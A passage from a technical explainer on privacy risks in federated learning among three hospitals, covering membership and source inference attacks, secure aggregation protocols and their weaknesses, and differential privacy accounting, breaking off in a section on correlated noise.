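Now suppose that the attacker has 10,000 candidates and only 100 are members. The attack still finds 80 of them, but it also accuses 20% of the 9,900 others, which is 1,980 people. Only 80 of its 2,060 accusations are right, a precision of about 4%. If π is the share of candidates who are members, then

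precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. When members are rare, the false-positive rate decides almost everything. With the same 10,000 candidates, LiRA's CIFAR-10 result at a false-positive rate of 0.1% would give about 8 correct accusations and 10 wrong ones, a precision of 46%. At 0.001%, where LiRA found 2.2% of members, precision would be about 96%. That attacker finds only two people, but can be nearly certain about both.

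The right value of π depends on what the attacker already knows. For someone who picks names from the region's population, π might be 1 in 100. It is much higher for a partner who knows that a person had a heart operation at one of the other two hospitals.

Carlini and colleagues use two hypothetical attacks to show why average accuracy can mislead. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any person. Both have the same accuracy on a balanced test, but only the first harms anyone.

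| Measure | What it gives | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | Share of correct guesses when half the candidates are members | Whether any single accusation is reliable |
| AUC (area under the curve) | Chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing | Performance at low false-positive rates, which barely affects the total |
| True-positive rate at a low false-positive rate | Share of members an attacker can find while accusing few others | How rare members are among the real candidates, and who the exposed people are |
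| Precision | Share of accusations that are right | How many members the attack misses, and the assumed share of members |

*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) adds a step to existing attacks so that, among the records they label as members, the expected share of non-members stays below a level the attacker chooses. If few of the candidates are members, the attack may label hardly any records as members.

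### What a federation gives the attacker

LiRA needs only the finished model's predictions, but the partners and the coordinator in a federation see far more. For their attack, Nasr and colleagues computed a candidate record's loss, gradients and layer outputs on five snapshots of the model from different training rounds, and trained a second network to turn these into a membership score.

A malicious client can also test for a record by adding the record's gradient to the model weights, rather than subtracting it as in normal training, and uploading the result. This raises the loss on that record. For example, Hospital 1 might raise the loss on one patient's record from 0.02 to 0.50. If Hospital 2 has the record, its next round of training lowers the loss again. If no hospital has it, the loss stays high and climbs as Hospital 1 repeats the attack.

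A malicious server can do the same, and can also isolate a victim by always leaving other clients' updates out of the model it sends back. The model then fits the victim's records more closely.

Nasr and colleagues tested four clients, and measured accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members:

| Data | Server only watches | Server isolates the victim and raises the loss | Client only watches | Client raises the loss |
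|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-100, AlexNet) | 85.1% | 92.1% | 73.1% | 76.3% |
| Texas hospital discharges | 66.4% | 71.7% | 62.4% | 66.4% |
| Shopping records | 72.4% | 82.5% | 65.8% | 69.8% |

Late snapshots revealed far more than early ones. On the photographs, a server that watched passes 5 to 25 was right 57.4% of the time, while one that watched passes 100 to 300 was right 85.1% of the time. Gradient matching tends to work best early in training, so no stage of training is safe for the hospitals. The accuracy of a client that only watched fell from 89.0% with two participants to 78.1% with three and 67.2% with five.

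These figures probably overstate what a real attacker could do, because the attackers already knew half of each target's training records. The figures also give little evidence of how well an attacker could identify members with very few false positives. The loss-raising tests used 100 members and 100 non-members, so wrongly labelling one non-member as a member gives a false-positive rate of 1%.

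*United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the non-members in a federation into records that no client holds and records that another client holds. Without defences, the target client's records are harder to tell from another client's than from outside records, because the shared model trained on both clients' records. When only some clients defended themselves, their records became hard to tell from outside records but easy to tell from those of undefended clients. A hospital that adds a defence alone could therefore make its patients easier to separate from its partners' patients.

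### Traits that have nothing to do with the task

An attacker may be more interested in Hospital 2's patients as a group than in any one patient. In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) showed that updates can reveal traits the model was not meant to learn. Their attacker needs some data with the trait and some without. At each snapshot of the model, the attacker computes the updates that each kind of data would produce and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The attacker then applies the classifier to the update that another participant sent.

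When two participants trained a network to recognise gender from photographs, this attack detected batches of people in sunglasses with an AUC of 1.0, although sunglasses had almost no correlation with gender. It also identified the medical specialty of the doctor being reviewed almost perfectly from a model that predicted review scores. The lower layers of the image network had separated the photographs by such traits, although the network was trained only to recognise gender.

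The attack weakened as the number of participants grew, with AUC on the face photographs around 0.8 for 12 participants and lower for more. When clients trained on all their data and the server averaged the models, the attacker could detect that a person's face was in a participant's data for only two of the four faces that Melis and colleagues report on. These tests also favoured the attacker, since 80% of the target's photographs showed the person in question. A change in Hospital 2's share of HIV patients from 1% to 2% would be much harder to detect.

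A model that generalises well can still leak this information. On student reviews, the attack inferred the author's gender with an AUC of 0.98 after two passes, while the model's accuracy on new essays was still improving. Dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting by randomly switching off parts of the network, made another trait easier to infer.

### Finding the hospital that held the record

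An attacker who knows that someone's record was in the training data can try to find out which client held it. *Source Inference Attacks* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that an honest-but-curious server can do this by computing the record's loss under each client's model and choosing the client with the smallest. If the three hospitals' models give a patient losses of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.28, the patient probably attended Hospital 2. The attack identified the right client up to 67.1% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It worked better when clients' models overfitted, which happened mainly when their data differed, as a cancer centre's and a children's hospital's would.

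Hu and colleagues argue that a client can hardly do this, because it sees only the shared model and knows little about the other participants. That does not hold for three hospitals that know one another. If Hospital 1 infers that the data include a patient who is not its own, the patient must come from one of the other two hospitals. If Hospitals 1 and 2 collude, they can compute Hospital 3's model by subtraction and test it directly.

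### Large and fine-tuned models

Recent evidence suggests that careful training removes much of the risk from the finished model. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, gave the attacker 256 shadow models. On CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 10.3% of members in the ordinary model. Standard methods against overfitting cut this to 2.7%. Fine-tuning a network pre-trained on public images cut it to 0.5%, while accuracy on new images rose from 93.6% to 97.0%. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning made BERT, a language model, harder to attack. However, larger models may be easier to attack, since Carlini and colleagues found this among networks of the same type.

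Precision also fell. Many papers set the attack's threshold using knowledge of which of the target's records are members, which a real attacker lacks. Jebreel and colleagues instead set it on the shadow models, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.001%. When 1% of the records were members, average precision against the CIFAR-10 model with anti-overfitting measures was 67%, and it varied widely from model to model.

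They suggest dividing the average loss on new records by the average loss on training records, a check that takes little compute and needs no attack. The ordinary CIFAR-10 model had a ratio of 71, although its accuracy on the two sets differed by only six percentage points. The ratio is only a rough guide. On Purchase-100, the only one of their four datasets that is tabular, like the hospitals' data, the ordinary model had a ratio of 1.70, yet LiRA identified 4.5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 45 times as many as guessing would.

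Their attacker sees only the finished model's predictions. Nasr and colleagues gave an attacker the model from before and after fine-tuning, which any federated client would have, and the attacker correctly distinguished fine-tuning records from non-members about 71% of the time on a balanced test. Bai and colleagues likewise argue that methods against overfitting fail when an attacker follows a record's loss over many rounds. If a suitable public model exists, fine-tuning it is still a good idea for the hospitals, but it mainly protects against outsiders.

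### A test for the three hospitals

Hospital 3 has 6,000 patients, enough to play all three hospitals on its own computers without anyone else seeing an extra update.

1. **Choose who is in.** For each run, toss a coin for every patient. Divide the 3,000 or so who are in among three simulated hospitals in the real proportions, about 300, 900 and 1,800. Keep all of a patient's records together, and put a few patients in two hospitals, since real patients move around. Score the patients left out entirely and the patients at the other simulated hospitals as two separate groups of non-members.
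2. **Train the shadow models.** One shadow model is a complete federated run with the real number of rounds, local steps and learning rate. Carlini and colleagues saw little benefit beyond 64 models, so 64 is a sensible minimum and 256 is better if it is affordable. With fewer than 64, estimate one variance for all patients instead of one each. Use each run once as the target and the others as its shadows, and set thresholds only on the shadows.
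3. **Attack from every role.** Run the loss threshold and LiRA on the finished model for an outsider. For a partner, add the shared model's loss at ten or so rounds, including late ones. For the coordinator, use each simulated hospital's own model at those rounds and try to name the patient's hospital. Then repeat with a client that raises the loss on chosen patients.
4. **Test a trait.** Run several dozen federations in which 1% of simulated Hospital 2's patients have HIV and several dozen in which 10% do. Train a classifier on the updates from half the runs and check whether it can sort the other half.
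5. **Report the results.** Give the true-positive rate at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1%, the number of people behind each, and precision when 1%, 10% and 50% of candidates are members. Report the spread between runs, and separate figures for patients with rare conditions, whom an average would hide.

With 3,000 patients left out of training, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means three are wrongly flagged as members, and one run cannot measure a rate of 0.001%. Pooling the runs helps less than it seems to, because the same 6,000 patients appear in all of them. The hospitals also shouldn't use one run to pick a few vulnerable patients for special protection, because Jebreel and colleagues found that the records LiRA flagged at very low false-positive rates changed a lot between runs, though rankings by likelihood ratio were steadier.

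A stronger attack might identify training records that existing attacks miss. *LeakBoost* (Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) tested image classifiers on which existing attacks did little better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.53 to 0.62. For each candidate image, the method builds a synthetic image that produces similar activity inside the network, then runs an existing gradient-based attack on the synthetic image. This raised the AUC to between 0.81 and 0.88. The method needs the model's weights, which every participating hospital has.

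If the attacks fail in Hospital 3's simulation, that is weakest as evidence of safety against source inference, because simulated hospitals that share one hospital's patients differ less than real ones do. Before real training starts, the hospitals could repeat the source inference test on public or synthetic records that reproduce the differences between them.

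## Hiding individual updates with secure aggregation

The server needs only the sum of the clients' updates to train the shared model. Secure aggregation provides this sum while hiding the individual updates. In the best-known protocol, developed at Google and described in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov et al., 2017), each client adds random numbers to its update, chosen so that they cancel when the server sums the uploads.

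### Masks that cancel

Suppose Hospitals 1, 2 and 3 hold the values 5, 7 and 9. Each pair agrees on a secret random number called a *mask*, which is 3 for Hospitals 1 and 2, −2 for Hospitals 1 and 3, and 4 for Hospitals 2 and 3. In each pair, the lower-numbered hospital adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it.

| | Value | Masks | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 5 | + 3 + (−2) | 6 |
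| Hospital 2 | 7 | − 3 + 4 | 8 |
| Hospital 3 | 9 | − (−2) − 4 | 7 |
| Sum | 21 | 0 | 21 |

With masks this small, the server could guess that an upload of 6 hides a value near 6. The real protocol uses whole numbers from 0 to R − 1 that wrap around like the hours on a clock, and draws each mask uniformly at random from the whole range. An upload is then equally likely to be any number in the range, whatever the client's value. R has to exceed the largest possible sum. Updates are not whole numbers, so clients first clip, scale and round them. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) describes these steps for an earlier version of the protocol.

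The server can still compute the weighted average. Each hospital multiplies its gradient by its number of records and masks both the product and the record count. With the gradients from the first section, the products are 2,000, 3,000 and −3,000. The server learns that they add up to 2,000 and that there are 10,000 records in all, so the average is 0.2. It no longer needs any single hospital's record count.

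### Agreeing on masks through the server

Phones can't contact each other directly, so they use *Diffie–Hellman key agreement* to agree on masks through the server without revealing the masks to it. For example, everyone might know the numbers 3 and 17. Hospital 1 picks the secret 4 and publishes the remainder of 3⁴ divided by 17, which is 13. Hospital 2 picks the secret 6 and publishes the remainder of 3⁶ divided by 17, which is 15. Hospital 1 then raises 15 to the power 4, Hospital 2 raises 13 to the power 6, and both get the remainder 16 after dividing by 17. The server sees only 13 and 15. With numbers this small it could find the secrets by trying every possibility, but that is infeasible with the 256-bit keys in Google's prototype.

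Both hospitals feed the shared number into a *pseudorandom generator*, which stretches it into a mask as long as the update, so they exchange a short key instead of a mask with millions of entries. They need new masks in every round. If Hospital 1 used the same masks twice and uploaded 6 and then 8, the server would know that the hospital's value had risen by 2.

### When a client drops out

Suppose Hospital 3 loses its connection before uploading. The two masked values the server holds add up to 6 + 8 = 14, but the original values add up to 12. The extra 2 comes from the masks that Hospitals 1 and 2 share with Hospital 3. The server could ask them to reveal those masks, but one of them might drop out as well.

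Clients prepare for this by splitting their secret keys into *shares*, one for each client, so that any t shares (the *threshold*) can rebuild a key but fewer than t reveal nothing about it. To hide the number 11 with a threshold of two, for example, a client draws the line 11 + 4x and gives out its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 15, 19 and 23. Any two of these points determine the line, and so its height of 11 at x = 0, but a single point is compatible with every possible secret. Higher thresholds use curves instead of lines. Clients encrypt the shares for each other, so the server can pass them on without reading them.

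This creates a new problem. If Hospital 3 is merely slow, the others may help the server to rebuild its masks, and then its upload of 7 arrives. The server computes 7 + (−2) + 4 = 9 and has Hospital 3's value. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have every client add a second, private mask, and share out the seed that generates it. If Hospital 3's private mask is 10, it uploads 17, and a server that knows only the pairwise masks gets 19. For each client, the survivors reveal either shares of its key, if it dropped out, or shares of its private seed, if it finished. They never reveal both. The whole protocol runs as follows:

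1. Each client sends its public keys, which the server passes on.
2. Each client sends the others encrypted shares of its secret key and its private seed.
3. Each client uploads its masked update.
4. The server announces who has finished, and the survivors send the shares it needs to remove the remaining masks.

A malicious server could tell half the clients that Hospital 3 had finished and the other half that it had dropped out, and so collect both kinds of share. To prevent this, clients sign the list of survivors and check each other's signatures before the last step. The threshold t must also satisfy 2t > n + c, where n is the number of clients and c is the number colluding with the server. For three hospitals with one colluder, the threshold is three, so the coordinator learns nothing unless every hospital finishes. Since the protocol then can't recover from a dropout, the hospitals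 could use plain cancelling masks and repeat any failed round. The coordinator and the colluding hospital would still learn the sum of the other two hospitals' updates.

### What it costs and what newer protocols change

For 1,024 clients with about a million 16-bit numbers each, the protocol multiplies each client's traffic by 1.73. By Bonawitz and colleagues' formula, three hospitals training a classifier with 5,201 parameters would each have about 18% more traffic than if they sent their updates openly.

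Dropouts slow the server down because it must regenerate the masks that each missing client shared with the remaining clients. In a single-threaded test with 1,000 clients and 100,000 numbers each, the server needed 5 seconds when every client finished, 3 minutes when 10% dropped out and 7 minutes when 30% did. Each client needed under 2 seconds.

Later protocols first reduced this overhead by having each client share masks with only some of the others. According to *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), a 2020 protocol of this kind handles thousands of clients per round and models with millions of parameters. More recent protocols try to spare phones from staying online for several steps. In *OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024), each client sends one message per aggregation, and the server's computation takes less than a second even as the number of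 clients grows. In another protocol, Willow, only a small committee has to do more than send one message, but its work grows in proportion to the number of clients. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) reduces that work to checking a short proof, which for 8 million clients is under 60 kilobytes and takes less than a second to verify.

Masks also hide bad updates. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest client could double its real values without the server noticing. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) points out that many defences against poisoned models can't run on masked updates because they compare clients' individual updates. *Armadillo* (2025) lets the server check masked inputs, but it assumes an honest-but-curious server, and its chosen settings allow for at most 5% corrupt clients and 5% dropouts.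 The three hospitals can instead agree on how each will check its own data and clip its own update.

### Homomorphic encryption and trusted hardware

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a server add numbers it cannot read. The Paillier scheme, a common choice, relies on the fact that multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents (3⁵ × 3⁷ = 3¹²), and uses randomness to hide the values. The hospitals could share one secret key and have the coordinator combine their encrypted updates. Unlike masks, this would hide both the sum and the classifier from the coordinator. But any hospital with the key could read another's upload if the coordinator passed it on. For this reason, *Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (2022) criticises a scheme that gives every participant the key.

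The alternative is to split the key so that several parties must cooperate to decrypt. Bonawitz and colleagues note that creating such a key needs either a trusted third party or a resource-intensive protocol. Encryption also makes uploads larger. With a standard 2,048-bit key, a Paillier ciphertext has 4,096 bits, 256 times as many as a single 16-bit number. Packing about a hundred numbers into each ciphertext reduces the upload to a little over twice its unencrypted size.

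With trusted hardware, by contrast, a program inside the sealed processor can read the updates. Meta's system for collecting statistics from phones, described in *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024), runs in Intel's enclaves. Auditors can inspect the program and its *hash*, a short fingerprint of its code. Before sending anything, a phone requests an *attestation*, a cryptographic proof of which program the processor is running, and encrypts its data so that only that program can read it. A phone can upload once and disconnect.

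| Method | What the server's operator sees | Whom the clients must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise masks | The sum | Enough of the other clients, and whoever vouches for their identities | Several steps, and slow recovery from dropouts |
| Homomorphic encryption, one key held by all clients | Nothing | Every client, since one colluder exposes them all | Larger uploads and slower arithmetic |
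| Homomorphic encryption, split key | Nothing, unless the key holders give it the sum | Enough of the key holders | As above, plus a costly key set-up |
| Two servers, each receiving a random-looking part of every update | The sum | The two operators not to collude | A second independent operator |
| Trusted hardware | Whatever the program releases | The chip maker, the program's inspectors and the hardware's resistance to leaks | Special processors and continuing audits |

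In the two-server design, Hospital 1 might send 40 to one server and −35 to the other. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) uses one round of communication, tolerates any number of dropouts, and lets clients check that the servers added correctly. It does not defend against malicious clients.

None of these methods protects the hospitals from one another, because each can still work out the sum from the new classifier.

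### What Google's systems use

Google has used pairwise masks in its Android keyboard, Gboard, but not for every model. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023), in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, report launching a model with about 1,000 parameters that decides when to correct a key press, then a next-word model for US English that combined secure aggregation with differential privacy. For other models, Google relied on internal access controls and code reviews to keep staff away from individual updates. Google Research's *Synthetic and federated* still describes training small keyboard models as depending on "a trusted server".

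Google has since turned towards hardware, including for the Japanese keyboard model described in the first section. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) explain that Google deployed two generations of secure aggregation at scale, but that the need for phones to stay online limited their use. Their new system combines encryption with trusted hardware. Each phone sends a single encrypted message, small committees of phones hold the hints needed to unlock the total, and the server adds the messages inside the trusted hardware. They expect researchers to keep finding *side channels*, indirect signals that leak data from such hardware, but the encryption still hides each phone's data from an attacker who breaks into it. The system collects statistics about Android safety features and does not train models.

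### What the sum still reveals

With two clients, each can still find the other's exact update by subtracting its own from the sum, and two of three hospitals can collude to find the third's in the same way. A better protocol can't prevent this, because anyone who knows the sum and all but one of the updates can calculate the missing one.

The sum also keeps anything that stands out in one update, such as the non-zero row for a rare disorder. The coordinator learns that some hospital has such a patient, but not which one. *Cronus* (2019) explains that membership inference on the aggregate likewise shows only that some party holds the record, while an attack on one party's update shows that this party holds it.

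The hospitals can measure how much secure aggregation helps by running the previous section's membership tests on both the individual updates and the sums. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026), which combines immune-cell data from several institutions, tests each site's results and the merged result separately, because secure aggregation does not limit what the published result reveals about a donor.

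An attacker can also compare sums from different rounds. If the sum is 21 with all three hospitals and 12 without Hospital 3, Hospital 3's value was 9, provided the other two values did not change. Lam, Wei and colleagues (2021) develop this into a general attack in *Gradient Disaggregation*, using sums from many rounds and records of how often each client took part. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) object in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* that this attack needs the server to send the same weights every round and clients to train on the same data, and that it fails when phones take part only once.

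Hospitals are more exposed because they train on the same records in every round. Late in training the weights barely change, so if Hospital 3 joins only one of two successive rounds and the other two hospitals join both, subtracting one sum from the other gives Hospital 3's approximate update. A server could get the exact update by falsely declaring that a finished round had failed and repeating it without Hospital 3. The server can't isolate an update this way if all three hospitals take part in every round.

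### Servers that send different models or invent clients

Pasquini and colleagues showed that a malicious server can get a single client's update without breaking the cryptography. To get Hospital 3's gradient, the server sends Hospital 3 the real model and sends Hospitals 1 and 2 a copy in which every ReLU is permanently off, so their gradients are zero on any data. The masks cancel, and the sum is 0 + 0 + 9 = 9, which is Hospital 3's gradient. The attack works equally well with a million clients. With federated averaging, the other clients return the weights they received, which the server can subtract.

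The clients with the dead model can notice that their whole gradient is zero and refuse to upload. If they all refuse, the number of uploads falls below the threshold and the server gets nothing. Hospital 3, the victim, sees nothing unusual. A second version of the attack is much harder to notice. The server trains the victim's model so that two chosen parameters get a non-zero gradient only if a particular record is in the batch, and it disables just those two parameters in everyone else's copy. In tests on three datasets of small photographs, the server always detected the record when it was present. Its overall accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 images and above 96% in every set-up, and its mistakes came from images that resembled the target.

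Clients can stop both versions by checking that they all have the same model. Pasquini and colleagues suggest two ways:

- Each client signs a hash of the model it received and sends it to the others through the server. If two hashes differ, the clients stop. This can add a communication step, which is a burden for phones but hardly matters to three hospitals.
- Clients generate their masks from both the shared secret and the model. Two clients with different models then produce different masks, which don't cancel, and the server gets 9 plus a random number. This needs no extra step.

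Neither check helps if the server sends the same malicious model to everyone, so clients still need the inspections described earlier. The checks also don't suit *asynchronous* training, in which clients work on different versions of the model by design. Pasquini and colleagues consider an efficient fix for that case an open problem. If each client adds noise before masking, the server learns less from an update it isolates, but it still knows which client sent it.

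The other way to isolate a client is to surround it with fake ones, as in the earlier example of 999 simulated phones. The protocol's security proof against a malicious server assumes a *public key infrastructure*, a trusted register of which signing key belongs to which client. Hospitals can build one by exchanging keys in person. For phones, the operator usually decides which devices are genuine. Gboard checks that a request comes from a real device, but Google's own service does the checking, so this protects Google from outsiders' fake phones, but not users from Google. Daly, Eichner and colleagues call scalable defences against fake clients an open problem.

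### A checklist for secure aggregation

- **Minimum group size.** Find out how many honest clients each sum contains after subtracting any that might collude. The hospitals should never run a round with two participants, and a fourth hospital would help. For phones, the client software should enforce the minimum itself, because users can't verify a rule inside the operator's company.
- **Who verifies identities.** The hospitals should exchange signing keys directly, not through the coordinator. If the operator of a phone system vouches for the phones, assume that it could invent some.
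- **What happens on dropout.** The hospitals should set the threshold to three, cancel any round that someone fails to finish, and repeat it with all three and new masks. In a phone system, check that clients sign the list of survivors and never reveal both kinds of share for the same client.
- **Whether everyone has the same model.** Compare signed hashes before uploading, or tie the masks to the model.

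## Limiting what any update reveals with differential privacy

Even with secure aggregation, the hospitals can work out the sum of the updates from each new classifier, and that sum depends on every patient whose data went into it. To protect the sum with differential privacy, the hospitals add random noise, which provably limits how much the result can reveal about any one patient, whatever the attacker already knows.

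### What epsilon and delta promise

Compare two versions of the hospitals' data, D and D′, that differ in one patient. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if every such pair, in either order, and every set S of possible results satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

This is easiest to read as a limit on membership inference. Let S be all the results that would lead an attacker to conclude that the patient was in the data. If the patient was in the data, the probability of S is the attack's true-positive rate (TPR). If not, it is the false-positive rate (FPR). So

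TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

The table below gives the limits when δ is small enough to ignore. The last column is for an attacker who initially puts the chance that someone was a patient at 1%.

| ε | Limit on TPR at an FPR of 1% | Limit on TPR at an FPR of 0.001% | How sure the attacker can become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.003% | 2.7% |
| 5 | None of any use | 0.15% | 60% |
| 10 | None of any use | 22% | 99.6% |

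At ε = 5 and a false positive rate of 1%, the formula limits the true positive rate to 148%, which is no restriction because a rate cannot exceed 100%. At ε = 10, the definition alone would allow an attacker to go from mild suspicion to near certainty.

The extra allowance δ has to be tiny. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a procedure that picks one person from a dataset of n people and publishes their record unaltered. This procedure can satisfy the definition if δ is above 1/n, so with 10,000 patients, the hospitals need a δ far below 0.0001. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) warns that people often misinterpret δ. A procedure with a non-zero δ may never publish a whole record, and the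 method of adding noise described below never does.

Differential privacy does not hide what an attacker could learn without the patient's data. If the classifier shows that smokers return to hospital more often, anyone who knows that a patient smokes learns something about that patient, even if the patient was not in the data. Differential privacy also protects groups less than individuals. Raising the share of Hospital 2's patients who have HIV from 1% to 10% means changing 270 of its 3,000 records, so a limit of ε = 1 for one patient becomes ε = 270 for the 270 together.

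### Clipping and noise

The standard method is DP-SGD, a private version of stochastic gradient descent. In each round, a hospital does the following:

1. It computes a separate gradient for every patient in the batch.
2. It scales down any gradient longer than the clipping bound C to length C.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients.
4. It adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. The number σ is the *noise multiplier*.

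In the two-patient example from the section on reconstruction, the patient with the record (3, 5) has the gradient (−1.2, −2.0) for the weights and −0.4 for the bias. This gradient has length 2.37, so with C = 1 the hospital shrinks it to (−0.51, −0.85) and −0.17. The other patient's gradient, 0.2 in every coordinate, has length 0.35 and stays as it is. Adding or removing any one patient can now change the sum of the gradients by at most 1.

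Clipping alone doesn't stop the division attack, as an earlier section showed, but adding noise does. If Hospital 1 trains on the first patient alone and the noise is (0.6, −0.3) and 0.5, the server receives (0.09, −1.15) and 0.33, and dividing the first by the second gives about (0.3, −3.5).

Clipping also distorts training. The two patients' unclipped gradients add up to (−1.0, −1.8) for the weights and −0.2 for the bias, but the clipped ones add up to (−0.31, −0.65) and 0.03, so the bias moves in the wrong direction. The patients who lose the most influence are those the model predicts worst, who are often unusual. Clipping also needs a separate gradient for each patient, which rules out batch normalisation because it lets every patient in a batch affect the others' gradients. The differentially private models that Bertoli attacked instead use layer normalisation, which works on one record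 at a time.

*Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) describes exactly how much protection Gaussian noise gives. An attacker trying to detect one person's presence can do no better than someone who sees a single number and has to decide whether it came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ = 1/σ, both with standard deviation 1. At a 1% false positive rate, the attacker finds at most 9% of members when σ = 1 and at most 75% when σ = 1/3.

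This description gives a tighter limit than the (ε, δ) formula. Noise with σ = 1 satisfies ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and from those two numbers the formula gives a limit of 80%, while this description gives 9%. Both limits are correct, but a single pair of ε and δ leaves out most of what the proof establishes, so anyone judging a system should also ask for the noise multiplier and the kind of noise.

The guarantee also depends on what "differ in one patient" means. Removing a patient moves the clipped sum by at most 1, but replacing a patient can move it by 2. Pillutla and colleagues use replacement by default, while Google's keyboard team uses removal. With the same noise on the sum, the attacker's limit is 9% under removal and 37% under replacement.

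### Accounting for many rounds

Every round releases another noisy sum computed from the same patients, and an attacker can average the noise away. *Accounting* means tracking the total privacy loss across rounds. The simplest rule is to add the epsilons. In an example from Near and Darais, ten analyses at ε = 0.1 each have a total ε of 1.

Under a much better rule for Gaussian noise, the total grows with the square root of the number of rounds. A thousand rounds with noise multiplier σ reveal as much as one round with σ/√1,000, so each round needs σ = 31.6 for the hospitals' 9% limit to hold after 1,000 rounds. Because the noise is added to a sum over 10,000 patients, it comes to about 0.003 per coordinate of the average gradient, and about 0.23 in total length over the classifier's 5,201 parameters. The average clipped gradient is at most 1 long, and much shorter late in training, so the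 noise would slow training but not necessarily make it fail. Training for 100 rounds would cut the noise's total length to about 0.07.

Many published guarantees use ρ, the parameter of a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP). Each round of Gaussian noise adds 1/(2σ²) to ρ, and the total equals μ²/2. For the hospitals' 1,000 rounds, ρ = 0.5.

Sampling can reduce the cost. Suppose each patient enters a given round with probability q, and nobody outside the hospital knows who was chosen. A round that would otherwise satisfy ε then satisfies

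ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))

Sampling 1% of patients (q = 1%) reduces an ε of 1 to 0.017, but an ε of 10 only to 5.4. The smaller batch offsets much of this gain, because the same noise is 100 times larger relative to a sum over 100 patients than to one over 10,000. So for the hospitals, sampling mainly saves computation. They can use it easily, because each draws its own patients and can keep the draw secret.

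### Protecting a record, a person or a whole client

Differential privacy protects whatever differs between the neighbouring datasets D and D′. *Record-level* protection covers one training record, and *client-level* protection covers everything one client contributed. In a knowledge graph, the record can be a single triple, as in DP-FLames, a defence designed for shared entity vectors.

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Google's keyboard, chose to protect users rather than single examples because one person types many examples, and hiding each example separately may not stop the model from memorising that person's data. Hospitals have the same problem if they store each admission as a record. By simple addition, a limit of ε = 1 per record becomes 10 for a patient with ten admissions. A hospital should therefore combine all of a patient's records into one gradient before clipping. The privacy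 accounting must still allow for patients who have attended two hospitals, because they contribute twice.

Client-level protection would add far too much noise here. Suppose the three hospitals clip their whole updates to length 1 and add noise with σ = 1. In a single round, the average of the three updates then carries noise of 0.33 per coordinate, with a total length of about 24 across the classifier, while the average update is at most 1 long.

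### Who adds the noise

Suppose 1,000 phones take part in a round, the clipping bound is 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The amount of noise in the average depends on who adds it.

| Who adds noise | Each one's noise | Noise per coordinate of the mean | What the server sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server, once (*central*) | 1 | 0.001 | Exact updates, or their exact sum under secure aggregation |
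| Every phone (*local*) | 1 | 0.032 | Noisy updates |
| All phones jointly, under secure aggregation (*distributed*) | 0.032 | 0.001 | A noisy sum |

Independent noise partly cancels, so if 1,000 phones each add noise with standard deviation 1, the noise in the sum has standard deviation √1,000 ≈ 32. In the distributed version, each phone adds noise with standard deviation 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.032, which gives a total of 1. Anyone who sees only the sum sees the same amount of noise as in the central version, and no one has to trust the server to add it.

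In the distributed version, each client's protection depends on the other clients adding their share of the noise. If 100 of the 1,000 phones leave out their noise, the total falls only from 1 to 0.95. If two of three hospitals collude, they can subtract their own noise, which leaves 0.58 to protect the third hospital's patients. Each hospital should therefore add the full amount itself. This increases the total noise modestly, by a factor of √3, from 0.003 to 0.0055 per coordinate in the 1,000-round example.

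For Google's keyboard, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, assume an honest-but-curious server that adds noise after summing the updates. For two of their models, secure aggregation also hid the individual updates. Secure aggregation requires rounding, which can make a clipped update slightly longer than the bound. Phones therefore repeat a randomised rounding until the result is within a slightly larger bound, and the privacy accounting uses that larger bound.

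### Noise that later rounds cancel

The server can only use phones that are available, so it cannot draw them uniformly at random, and the sampling formula does not apply. *Correlated noise* works without random sampling. The model after 1,000 rounds is the starting model plus the sum of 1,000 updates. If each round adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in that sum has a standard deviation of about 32. Less noise builds up if each round subtracts some of the noise that earlier rounds added.

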